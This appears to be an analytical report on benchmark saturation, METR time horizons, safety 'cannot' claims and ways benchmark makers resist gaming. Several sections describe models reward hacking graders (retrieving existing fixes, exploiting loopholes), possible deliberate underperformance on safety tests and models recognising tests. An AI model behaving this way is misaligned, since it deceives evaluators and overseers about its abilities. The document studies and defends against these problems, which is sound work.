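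Real hard sets can exceed that level, since Aggarwal and Hu's method flagged 58% of the longest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Impossible items usually distort rankings less than estimates of ability, because they lower every honest model's score. The models with abilities of 3 and 4 would still rank in the right order on average, but their expected gap on the hard items would shrink from about 4.6 items to 1.8.

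### How quickly the remaining items wear out

A main score made of standard items may separate models well when a benchmark is new but stop doing so as models improve. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines how common this is. It distinguishes saturation from stagnation, in which the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable but not near the benchmark's ceiling.

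Their index compares the gap between the best model and the fifth best, $s_1-s_5$, with the standard error of that gap:

$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^2\right]$$

The saturation measure is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and close to 0 when the gap is large. By this measure, 29 of the 60 language benchmarks examined were saturated, and older benchmarks were more likely to be.

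The count depends a good deal on how one calculates the noise. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items, so a test of 100 items counts as if it had 10. They do this to stop a few enormous benchmarks from seeming unsaturated just because of their size. When they used the actual number instead, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five saturation categories, although the order from least to most saturated was much the same.

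For the top five of the eight models in Cognition's comparison on FrontierCode 1.1, the saturation index is 0.90 when calculated with the square root of the number of main tasks (100), which puts the benchmark in the most saturated category. With all 100 tasks counted, the index is 0.36, or moderate. The index also cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation by itself, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. The best score on FrontierCode 1.1 was 54.6%, so the benchmark was far from solved.

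Akhtar and colleagues also found that benchmarks built by experts lasted longer, whereas keeping the test data private made little difference. The evidence for the second finding is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If it holds, it suggests that benchmarks stop being useful mainly because models improve, and less because answers leak. Protecting the standard items from gaming would then do little to make them last longer.

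A theoretical account of the same decline comes from Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. They write a benchmark's ability to distinguish models as a weighted sum over its items:

$$B = \sum_j \omega_j\,\phi(\theta_j - c)\,(1-z_j)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is an item's difficulty, $\omega_j$ is its weight, and $c$ is the ability of the leading models. The function $\phi$ is highest when difficulty and ability are equal. The variable $z_j$ runs from zero to one and measures how far contamination or tuning has spoiled the item. As $c$ rises, easy items contribute less and less, until nearly all the useful evidence comes from what Esposito and Zhang call the "hard tail".

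This follows from the shape they assume for $\phi$, not from observations of real benchmarks, but item information has the same shape, and the FrontierCode results fit it. The name is a little misleading because, by their own formula, items far beyond the leading models contribute as little as items far below them. The most useful items are therefore near the models' current level, which may be the middle of a benchmark one month and its hardest third the next.

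They also argue that easy items are more exposed to contamination, because specialists write hard items in controlled settings and fewer copies of them circulate. That would make the hard items even more valuable. The argument is more plausible for private tests than for public ones, whose easy and hard items tend to leak together.

Hard items also take scarce expert time. Esposito and Zhang assume that the expense of writing an item rises faster and faster with its difficulty. FrontierCode's contributors spent more than 40 hours on each task, so its 50 Diamond tasks took at least 2,000 hours of skilled work. Moving them to a set that developers may skip would leave much of that work unused, although the easier tasks also took more than 40 hours each.

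### Learning more from items that every model solves

If a benchmark maker keeps only the easier items, the results may still contain evidence beyond whether each answer is correct. One model may go straight to the correct answer, while another tries several wrong approaches first. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, tested whether such differences predict how models will do on harder work.

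The researchers simulated saturation using benchmarks that still had difficult items. For each half-year, they took the three most capable models from the previous half-year and selected the items all three had solved. They gave their prediction methods only the transcripts, or full records, of correct solutions to those items. They withheld the remaining, harder items and used the methods to predict each new model's ability on them. The main test covered 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

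The best method had an AI judge compare transcripts from two models at a time and decide which gave stronger evidence of ability. Its mean squared error was 0.26, about a fifth of the error from using the saturated scores alone. Scoring transcripts one at a time, measuring simple features such as length, and comparing numerical summaries of the text had errors between 0.86 and 1.01, and none of the three was a statistically significant improvement on the scores alone.

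That comparison makes the judge look somewhat better than it should. When every model solves every item, the scores can't distinguish the models, so the researchers' baseline gives each new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models. New models are usually better than that, so adding the typical half-yearly improvement would probably have made the baseline harder to beat.

The method also needs evidence that outsiders often can't get. Companies with closed models don't consistently publish their models' written reasoning, so the main tests of recent reasoning models used mostly open ones. Removing that reasoning from the transcripts more than tripled the error in coding, cybersecurity and science. Removing the records of tool use roughly quadrupled the error in cybersecurity but made no difference in coding.

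Results from earlier years were uneven. In mathematics and science, the AI judge did no better than the baseline in four of ten half-years. In early 2025, it underestimated the first reasoning models, which worked through problems in a way the older reference models had not. The method was least reliable when a new kind of model appeared, which is when readers most need a good estimate.

Transcripts also cannot fully replace hard items. To turn the judge's comparisons into an estimate of ability, the researchers needed to know the reference models' abilities, which they measured on the harder items. A benchmark that uses this method therefore still needs someone to run its hard items on a group of recent models, and to repeat this as newer models replace them.

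## Which claims about frontier models need the hard items?

The missing hard items matter more for some claims about a model than for others. A developer needs them to argue that its newest model is too weak to be dangerous, while a company choosing an assistant for routine office work may not need them at all. The table sorts five common claims by the evidence they need.

| Claim | Is a standard set enough? | Likely error if the stress set is missing |
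|---|---|---|
| "This model is reliable at ordinary tasks" | Yes, if it has enough sound items that resemble the work | Little, unless the work includes hard cases |
| "A is better than B" | Only while both models still fail a fair number of standard items | A false tie, or the wrong winner for hard work |
| "Ability is growing at this rate" | Only until the newest models get close to the ceiling | Steady progress looks like a slowdown |
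| "The model can do X", where X is hard | No | Nobody notices the ability |
| "The model cannot do X", where X is hard | No | Readers mistake a missing result for an inability |

### Reliability, rankings and growth

Claims about reliability need more items rather than harder ones. Suppose a model passes all 80 standard items in the invented benchmark. A model that fails 3.7% of such tasks would have only a 5% chance of a perfect score, so this model's failure rate is probably below about 4%. To show a failure rate below 1% with the same confidence, it would have to pass about 300 items in a row. Those items would also have to be sound. If 2% of them have wrong answer keys, a model that answers every item correctly will score only 98%.

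Ranking models requires hard items once the models solve nearly all the others. Most of the evidence that Claude Fable 5 was better than Claude Opus 4.8 at FrontierCode came from the hardest 50 tasks. A buyer who only needs a model for easy work might reasonably consider the two equal.

Growth rates are easier to get wrong. If a series of models gained one unit of ability a year on the Rasch scale and was tested each year on items with a difficulty of 0, its scores could be 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The yearly gain would fall from 23 points to 3 even though ability was growing at a constant rate.

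A growth rate can also be too high if the items all come from an area where models improve unusually fast. In November 2026, METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and might exaggerate the real improvement. Harder items of the same kind wouldn't resolve this doubt, because it is about work that software can't grade. Outsiders can't resolve it either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

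### "Can" and "cannot"

One success on a hard item shows that a model can do that task, provided someone has ruled out a leaked answer, a shortcut, a lucky guess and a test that accepts bad work. Failures on other attempts show that the model is unreliable, but they don't show that it can't do the task.

An unreliable ability can still matter. A model that succeeds at a hard task 5% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts. If the user can recognise a success, for instance because they gain access to a server, the failed attempts may do them little harm.

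Failure is harder to interpret than success. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have had the wrong tools or too little time, or have failed on purpose. The item may also be impossible. A claim that a model cannot do a task therefore requires hard items, a serious attempt to draw out the ability, and evidence that somebody could have solved the items.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first tries a new model on a small separate set of tasks to choose a suitable harness and fix failures unrelated to ability. It then runs each task in the main set six times, checks that the model had a large enough token budget, and has several people review any run that might involve reward hacking. This work to draw out the model's abilities usually takes at least one or two weeks. A developer that runs an optional stress set once, with default settings,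 learns much less from a failure.

Evaluators also need reason to think the model was trying. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it had another AI system review the model's reasoning and concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. Its *Progress Report* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to a checklist increased METR's confidence in the measured abilities. Both checks depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

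The strength of a "cannot" claim depends on the number of sound items. If a model attempts 20 sound hard items and fails them all, its true success rate on items like these is probably below 14%. If 12 of the 20 are impossible, as in the earlier example, only eight failures count and that upper limit rises to 31%. With no hard items, there is no upper limit. Repeating the same few items doesn't help much, because models tend to be consistent. Of the tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time and failed about another third every time.

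METR's latest tests include fairly good evidence for a "cannot" claim. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). People design useful evaluations, so the task is possible, and failing it is more informative than failing a puzzle nobody has solved. A different harness or better instructions might still change the result.

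### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known attempt to measure how far a model's ability extends. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it as the length of task that a model completes with 50% probability, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. The model is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes.

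For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or security to do the work, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

$$P = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^a}$$

$P$ is the model's chance of success, $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's horizon (the human time at which its chance of success is 50%), and $a$ sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. For a model with a horizon of 16 hours and $a$ equal to 1, the chance is 80% on a four-hour task and 20% on a 64-hour task.

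METR can estimate a model's ability only if the test includes tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR brackets a model's ability between easy tasks it can solve and harder ones it can't.

A few failures can also move the estimate a lot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed nearly 60% of tasks that took people one to two hours, yet METR estimated its horizon at 59 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* attributes the low estimate to the model failing every task in the two-to-four-hour range. Removing those tasks would have raised the estimate.

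By 2026, METR was running out of long tasks. In January, it enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and roughly doubled the number that take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). The table shows how far the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was above the estimate before and after the change.

| Model | Tasks in the suite | Tasks of 8 hours or more | Upper limit divided by the estimate |
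|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 170 | 14 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 228 | 31 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 228 | 31 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 228 | 31 | 3.4 or less |

Adding long tasks nearly halved the figure for Opus 4.5, but the uncertainty returned with the stronger Opus 4.6. Lee estimates its horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

METR estimated Mythos Preview's horizon only as at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours (The Decoder, *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*). Five of the 228 tasks were that long. METR did not necessarily measure Mythos better than Opus 4.6, even though the interval for Mythos is narrower. In March, METR (2026) had noted that no task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, and that its estimates depended more on the choice of curve as models passed more of the suite. METR now labels any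 measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

Five tasks provide little evidence about a model's horizon. With $a$ equal to 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would pass 2.5 of five 16-hour tasks on average, and a model with a 32-hour horizon would pass only 3.3.

The uncertainty carries over to growth rates. Lee puts GPT-5, from August 2025, at three hours. Going from there to Opus 4.6's estimated 12 hours in February 2026 means a doubling every three months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5 hours, the doubling time was about eight months, and if it was 66 hours, it was under six weeks. A trend fitted to many models is steadier, but people look at the newest models when they ask whether progress is speeding up.

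The same proportional increase in time horizon may not always reflect the same gain in ability, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Detecting any further change in this relationship beyond the suite's longest tasks would require adding longer ones.

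METR added some hard tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the update, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones and that some are more open-ended. The human times for the new tasks are estimates, so METR has extended its scale but can place these tasks on it less precisely.

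Other people have extended the scale without new tasks. In one chart, Benjamin Todd, founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, which is longer than any task in METR's January suite. The estimate might be right, but it assumes that the link between the index and the horizon still holds at lengths where METR had no tasks to check it.

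### Claims that a model is too weak to be dangerous

A wrong horizon mostly misleads forecasters, but in a safety argument the same mistake could lead a developer to use or release a model it should have held back.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* assesses how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. It argues partly that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which would let them do harm unnoticed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training, which is meant to give a model acceptable goals. They also weren't confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk.

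The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, though it made no redactions. METR accepted the argument that risk was low because the models had limited ability. This is a "cannot" claim, and it holds only until a model gains the ability. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that abilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

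A low score on standard items is evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but the test stops providing that evidence once models score near the ceiling. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because carrying out the real threat may be far harder than anything in the test. At that point, the developer can find harder tasks, turn to other kinds of evidence, or assume that the model has the ability and protect against it.

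Other evidence can be poor. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae reports that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because employees had answered with little thought and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets capability thresholds, including one for models that could automate AI research and development. In a February report, Anthropic argued that the risk from such automation was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* argues that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

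The August report updated that threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both judgements can be right. The first allows a wide margin for error, but the second needs a precise measurement near the threshold, where a saturated test gives the least information.

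Safety tests also reverse the usual incentive to seek a high score by choosing a good harness and giving the model plenty of time. If a developer wants to show that its model lacks a dangerous ability, it gains from making less effort to elicit that ability or from skipping the hard items. The model could also have an incentive to underperform if it recognises the test, and Anthropic concedes in its report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Leaving hard items out of a headline score does not address either kind of underperformance.

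### What buyers need to know

Most people read benchmark results to find out whether a model will do their work, not to write safety cases. There is a good argument that they learn little from very hard items.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's horizon with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. The models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates from benchmark scores were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, even though Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

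Some of that gap comes from how the benchmark figures are produced. The people METR pays to do its tasks are new to the project, and Naam cites an estimate that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. The figures are also extrapolated from general ability scores. But a tenfold correction would still leave a gap of three or four times, and METR itself has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. A buyer would learn about these problems from a trial on a sample of their own work, but not from adding harder, automatically graded items to the benchmark.

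Hard items can also hide how useful a model is. Claude Opus 4.8 failed most of FrontierCode's hardest 50 tasks but did well on the easiest 50. A programmer who hands over only the easy jobs would care much more about the second result. METR found that even at Anthropic, researchers use the company's models mainly as assistants, so a person can take over when the model gets stuck.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, objects to the 50% standard. He argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that reliability is the main weakness of generative AI and that METR's suite has plenty of room left if the standard is 80% or 95% success. The fitted curve supports this. For a model with a 16-hour horizon and $a = 1$, success reaches 95% only on tasks of about 50 minutes or less, and 99% only on tasks of under 10 minutes. At those standards, shorter tasks could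 separate strong models again, and week-long tasks would not be needed.

METR gives practical reasons for not measuring at 99% reliability. A 99% score would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks would have a large effect on the result. For a score aimed at buyers, that would still be worth the money, since short tasks are much cheaper to run than long ones. It wouldn't help with dangerous abilities, because a model that breaks into a well-defended server once in 20 attempts is dangerous but fails every reliability standard that Marcus proposes.

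## Can hard items stay in the score and still resist gaming?

Benchmark makers can keep hard items in the main score and use other protections against gaming, though no single protection works against every form of it.

| Measure | Gaming it can stop | Gaming it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave hard items out of the score | Gaming of those items to raise the headline | Gaming of the standard items | Less precise scores for the strongest models |
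| Repair items and graders | Reward hacking through known flaws | Contamination of sound items | Repeated expert work, and a break with old scores |
| Test items before they count | Reward hacking through flaws the testers find | Flaws that only stronger models find | Many hours per item |
| Keep items private and replace them | Contamination, and tuning to particular items | Reward hacking | Outsiders can't check the items |
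| Require and publish full results | Selective reporting | Contamination and reward hacking | Running every item for every model |
| Give no credit for hacked successes | Reward hacking that reviewers detect | Hacking that they miss | Reviewing the records of successful runs |

### The repair of CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of a published scientific paper from its code and data. At the Hard level, which has 45 tasks, the agent has to install the software and work out what to run on its own. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% in the Claude Code harness with automatic marking. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes how the benchmark's makers then checked the answers by hand. They accepted answers to eight tasks that automatic marking had judged too strictly and removed a task whose data had gone offline, which raised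 the score to 95%.

The correction didn't change which agent ranked first on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, because this agent was already ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had 62%. But the leaderboard gives a hand-checked score only for the winner, so the new 33-point gap probably overstates its lead.

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) then examined the whole benchmark. They used an AI tool to search the records of the best agents' runs for correct work marked wrong and for right answers reached without reproducing the paper. People then checked the flagged cases and all the failures. They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks and shortcuts in 20. Four tasks had both, so 31 had some problem. One task asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the order in which the plotting software assigns colours.

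Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10 new ones. The result, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks. They don't compare the same agents before and after the repair, but two agents appear in both sets of results:

| Agent | CORE-Bench Hard, automatic marking | CORE-Bench v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | 77.8% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, the makers' own harness | 42.2% | 82.1% |

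With the newer Opus 4.6, CORE-Agent solved all 39 tasks and Claude Code solved 36. The gap between the two harnesses had shrunk from 16 tasks to three, and CORE-Agent now led. The repair may have caused some of this, but the tasks, the marking and some of the agents' settings also changed.

The repaired benchmark can't separate the best agents, because one set-up scored 100% and five others each missed one task. Closing the shortcuts made high scores more trustworthy but didn't make the test harder.

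Nadgir and colleagues also built CORE-Bench OOD (for "out of distribution"), with 19 tasks, mostly from engineering, physics and economics. The original benchmark covered computer science, social science and medicine. If developers had tuned their agents to those subjects, scores should fall on the new ones. Twelve set-ups of OpenAI's Codex agent averaged 94% on v1.1 and 91% on the new suite. The top of the ranking changed, but each task is worth more than five percentage points, so a single failure can move an agent several places. The small average drop is some evidence against heavy tuning to particular subjects, but weaker evidence against tuning to the format, because both suites require the same kind of work.

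Repairing hard items takes a lot of labour, and some of it has to happen after release. For the new suite, Nadgir and colleagues started with 30 tasks, added six and discarded 17. When CORE-Bench came out, the best agents scored about 20% and rarely got far enough to reach the faulty marking or find the shortcuts. The faults in a hard item may therefore appear only when models can nearly solve it, which is also when the item is most useful.

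### Closing shortcuts in the grader

Correcting a benchmark's answers does little to stop a model from tricking its grader. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks of command-line work. Frontier models given only the task descriptions could cheat on 323 of the tasks, or 16%.

Zhong and colleagues then used AI agents in a loop where one attacked a grader and another patched it. The weaker Gemini 3 Flash ran the loop on KernelBench, a test of code for graphics chips. Afterwards, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate at cheating fell from 76% to zero, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 61% to zero. On 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, the loop cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate only from 39% to 17%. As in the Berkeley audit, the attackers were looking for exploits, so these rates don't measure how often models cheat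 in ordinary use.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) gives higher figures: 22% of 1,860 tasks and 53% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Both papers report exactly 3,632 records of cheating, so they probably draw on much of the same data and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. In the second paper, a single task often had several exploits. Blocking one may leave the others open, so the maker has to search again after every repair.

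Much of the cheating on tasks based on real software is done by looking up the existing fix. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. The audit found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. The model's scores dropped sharply when Cursor sealed the projects' history and restricted internet access. Cursor has a commercial interest in how coding models compare, but Dan and colleagues saw a similar drop when they blocked GitHub.

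A benchmark can keep hard tasks in the score by restricting access, but this works only for people who run the restricted version. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes blocking GitHub in the organisation's own copy and warns that the official copies may remain open to the same exploits. A benchmark maker therefore has to say which version a published score must come from.

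### Testing items before they count

A benchmark maker can also look for faults before an item counts toward the score. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *BenchBench* on questions that AI models had written. The models produced 16,669 questions on computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's thoughts. Some were "adversarial", meaning they targeted a likely weakness in other models.

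Software rejected badly formed questions. Answers from a panel of at least ten models, along with an AI judge, helped identify ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. These checks left 14,893 questions, or 89%. Zheng and colleagues treat an adversarial question as effective only if it passes the checks and also lowers strong models' scores.

They also found that question-writing models with more rejected questions tended to produce sets that separated strong and weak models less well, even after the rejected questions were removed (correlation −0.62). But this correlation is based on only six question-writing models, and one of them, GPT-5-mini, has both the fewest rejects and the best separation. Without GPT-5-mini, the correlation is about −0.15. The result is therefore weak evidence that faulty questions separate models poorly, though the idea is plausible on other grounds.

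The judge may also have missed some bad questions. On one set of questions in Chinese, strong models' accuracy was 62 points lower on Qwen3-Next's adversarial questions than on its standard ones. Bad questions could account for part of that gap, because Qwen3-Next had the highest rejection rate of the six and its surviving questions were the worst at separating models.

For FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues relied on people who knew the software. Each task's author had to attack the task before it could enter the benchmark:

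1. The author plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass with a wrong or incomplete solution. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, also looks for new ways to cheat.
2. The author writes a valid solution that differs from the official one. If it fails, the marking is too rigid.
3. The author writes four solutions of different quality, to check that the marking can tell them apart.
4. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review the task, and researchers solve a random sample of tasks themselves.

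The first step checks for bad work that passes and the second for good work that fails, while a failure screen checks for neither. Lu and colleagues report an 81% lower rate of wrongly accepted solutions than on SWE-Bench Pro, though elsewhere in their post the 81% refers to marking errors of both kinds. Cognition made the comparison itself and doesn't separate the effects of the four steps.

Even careful task writers can set a standard that other programmers would dispute. One FrontierCode task asks for a new function to print all warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The program's output matched the official solution's, but the model failed because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. One maintainer might well reject the code for that reason, but another might accept it, and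 the task would be easier under that standard.

The 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours of work in all. Such checks don't stop a model from finding the official solution elsewhere, so FrontierCode also needs privacy and rules on internet use.

### Private items and fresh draws

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private and its design public. The content includes the questions, answers and scoring method. The design covers what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT, the US college admissions test, roughly follows this model. Students don't see the live questions in advance, but the College Board publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

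Their evidence is economic theory and five case studies, and they don't measure how much gaming privacy prevents. In one example they cite, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones, which suggests why privacy might help. Akhtar and colleagues, by contrast, saw little benefit from privacy in the few private benchmarks they studied.

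Test items are harder to keep private when testing AI models than when testing students. A student leaves the exam remembering a few questions, but when a tester sends an item to a model on its developer's servers, the developer receives the full text and could log it for later training. The US government's face recognition tests avoid this problem because companies submit their software to NIST, which runs it on data the companies never see. Developers of leading AI models may be unwilling to hand them over. The alternative is a contract that forbids logging, but outsiders would find it hard to check whether the developer complied.

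Replacing the items limits what a developer can gain from logs. Suppose a maker has 400 private hard items and draws 20 at random for each round of testing. If used items go back into the pool, a developer who logs everything will have seen about 40% of the pool after ten rounds:

$$1-(1-0.05)^{10} \approx 0.40$$

If the maker retires each item after one use, the developer never sees a logged item again, but the pool lasts only 20 rounds. At FrontierCode's rate of 40 hours per item, replacing the 20 items used in each round takes 800 hours of skilled work.

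Mixing public and private items can help detect contamination. If the two sets are equally difficult, a model that does much better on the public set may have trained on it. Hard sets are often too small for this check. If a model solves 50% of 20 public hard items and 30% of 20 private ones, the gap is only 1.3 standard errors. Each set would need about 46 items for the same gap to reach two standard errors.

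Secrecy also makes faulty items harder to find and conflicts of interest harder to judge. Truong and colleagues point out that Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards, also sells training data to AI developers. The tasks in that data might resemble the ones in its tests, and outsiders can't compare them.

They count the scoring formula as content, so their advice implies keeping it private too. The evaluation game described earlier gives some theoretical support for this. But Truong and colleagues also cite work in which secrecy makes the evaluation less accurate. Buyers would also find it hard to interpret a headline score with a secret formula. Publishing the formula and hiding the items seems a better compromise for a public benchmark.

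### Publishing more than one number

A benchmark can keep developers from hiding weak results on hard items by requiring separate results for those items, as GLUE did. When every item counts toward the score, separate scores for easy, medium and hard items serve the same purpose. Readers could work out such scores from FrontierCode's nested sets.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that makers should publish results for every item, including the models' answers. An average can't show whether a score rose because models improved or because some items leaked. If results on a few items suddenly improve while results on similar ones don't, a leak is a likely explanation. Item results also make it possible to search for wrong answer keys, as Land and Bikel did. Jiang and colleagues have started a public collection of such data, called OpenEval. They argue that the data helps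 diagnose problems, but they don't test whether publishing it changes what developers do.

Publishing item-level results can conflict with keeping items private. The benchmark's maker could list passes and failures under code numbers and release the questions only after retiring them, but a developer who had logged the items might still match them to the results and learn which answers were right. Publishing an item's results only after retiring it would be safer, but outsiders would then find faults later.

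### Taking credit away from hacked successes

The maker can also accept that some shortcuts will remain and refuse to reward them. Terminal-Bench 2.0 requires submitters to provide a full record of every successful attempt. An AI judge reads the records, and a success that relied on a loophole, such as finding the solution online, scores zero. Submitters can challenge the judge's decision.

Terminal-Bench treats cheating by the people who submit an agent more severely. If they alter the test or give the agent information about particular tasks, the organisers remove the whole submission. They removed the agent OB-1 because its program contained encrypted solutions. When another agent, ForgeCode, downloaded solutions and added them to its own instructions, the organisers changed those successes to zeros. Some violations may be innocent. Terminal-Bench (2025) had earlier replaced an OB-1 score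 with a footnote because OB-1's developers had changed the time limits, apparently without realising that this meant the result could not be compared with others.

The named cases show that reviewers can catch gaming on a public benchmark, but not how much they miss. In the earlier example, a caught item scored zero, so honest work earned more points than gaming once reviewers caught more than half of the gamed items. If each caught item instead scores −1, a unit of effort spent on gaming earns $2(1-p)-2p$ points on average, where $p$ is the chance of detection. The same effort spent on honest work earns one point, which is more than gaming earns once $p$ exceeds a quarter. A heavier penalty therefore makes up for weaker detection, but it also does more harm when the judge mistakes honest work for gaming.

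Scoring a hacked success as zero can also make a model look weaker than it is. With GitHub blocked, Dan and colleagues' model could still solve about two thirds of the tasks whose solutions it had copied, and zeros on all of them would have hidden that ability. To support a claim about what a model can do, the maker should close the shortcut and run the item again.

### A specification for benchmark makers

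The following rules keep hard items in the headline score. "Evidence" means that published data support the reason for a rule, though nobody has tested the full set of rules on AI developers. "Judgement" means that a choice has no direct evidence behind it.

| | Rule | Support |
|---|---|---|
| **Who runs what** | The maker runs every model on the standard items, the hard items and a trial set, in one fixed harness. | Evidence that harnesses change scores and that developers sometimes omit tasks. HELM shows that central testing is possible. |
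| | If the hard items are too expensive, the maker runs a random sample of them. The developer never chooses which. | Judgement |
| **What counts** | Standard items make up 90% of the headline and hard items 10%. Both separate scores appear beside it. | Theory favours a reduced weight over zero. The figure of 10% is judgement. |
| | Trial items don't count. | Established practice in education |
| | A hacked success scores zero. The maker then closes the shortcut, reruns the item and reports the new result separately. | Terminal-Bench uses the first part. The rerun is judgement. |
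| **When items move** | New items start in the trial set. They enter the score when someone other than the author has solved them, a valid alternative solution passes, and deliberate attempts to cheat fail. | Evidence that unchecked hard sets contain many faults. The exact conditions are judgement. |
| | If every model fails an item, an expert reviews it. It stays in the score if it is sound. | Evidence from photographs and coding tasks that such items are often faulty |
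| | A suspect item returns to the trial set for all models. If the fault is real, the maker repairs or deletes it and recalculates old scores. | Evidence from CORE-Bench that new faults appear as models improve |
| | A hard item becomes a standard item when three of the best five models solve it honestly in two successive rounds. | Judgement |
| | Private items retire after a fixed number of rounds and become public practice items. | Theory supports replacing items. The schedule is judgement. |
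| **What to disclose** | The harness and its version, time limits, internet access, the number of runs and every completed result | Evidence that these settings and choices can change scores |
| | The number of hacked successes, all changes to items, who funded the benchmark and who has seen the private items | Judgement |
| | Results for each item, under a code number, once it retires | Evidence that item results reveal faults. The delay is judgement. |

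Unlike SPEC's rules, these disclosure rules would prevent a developer from keeping a completed result private. Even the harness version can affect a score. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's accuracy on CORE-Bench v1.1 was about 40% higher with one version of the Codex harness than with a later one.

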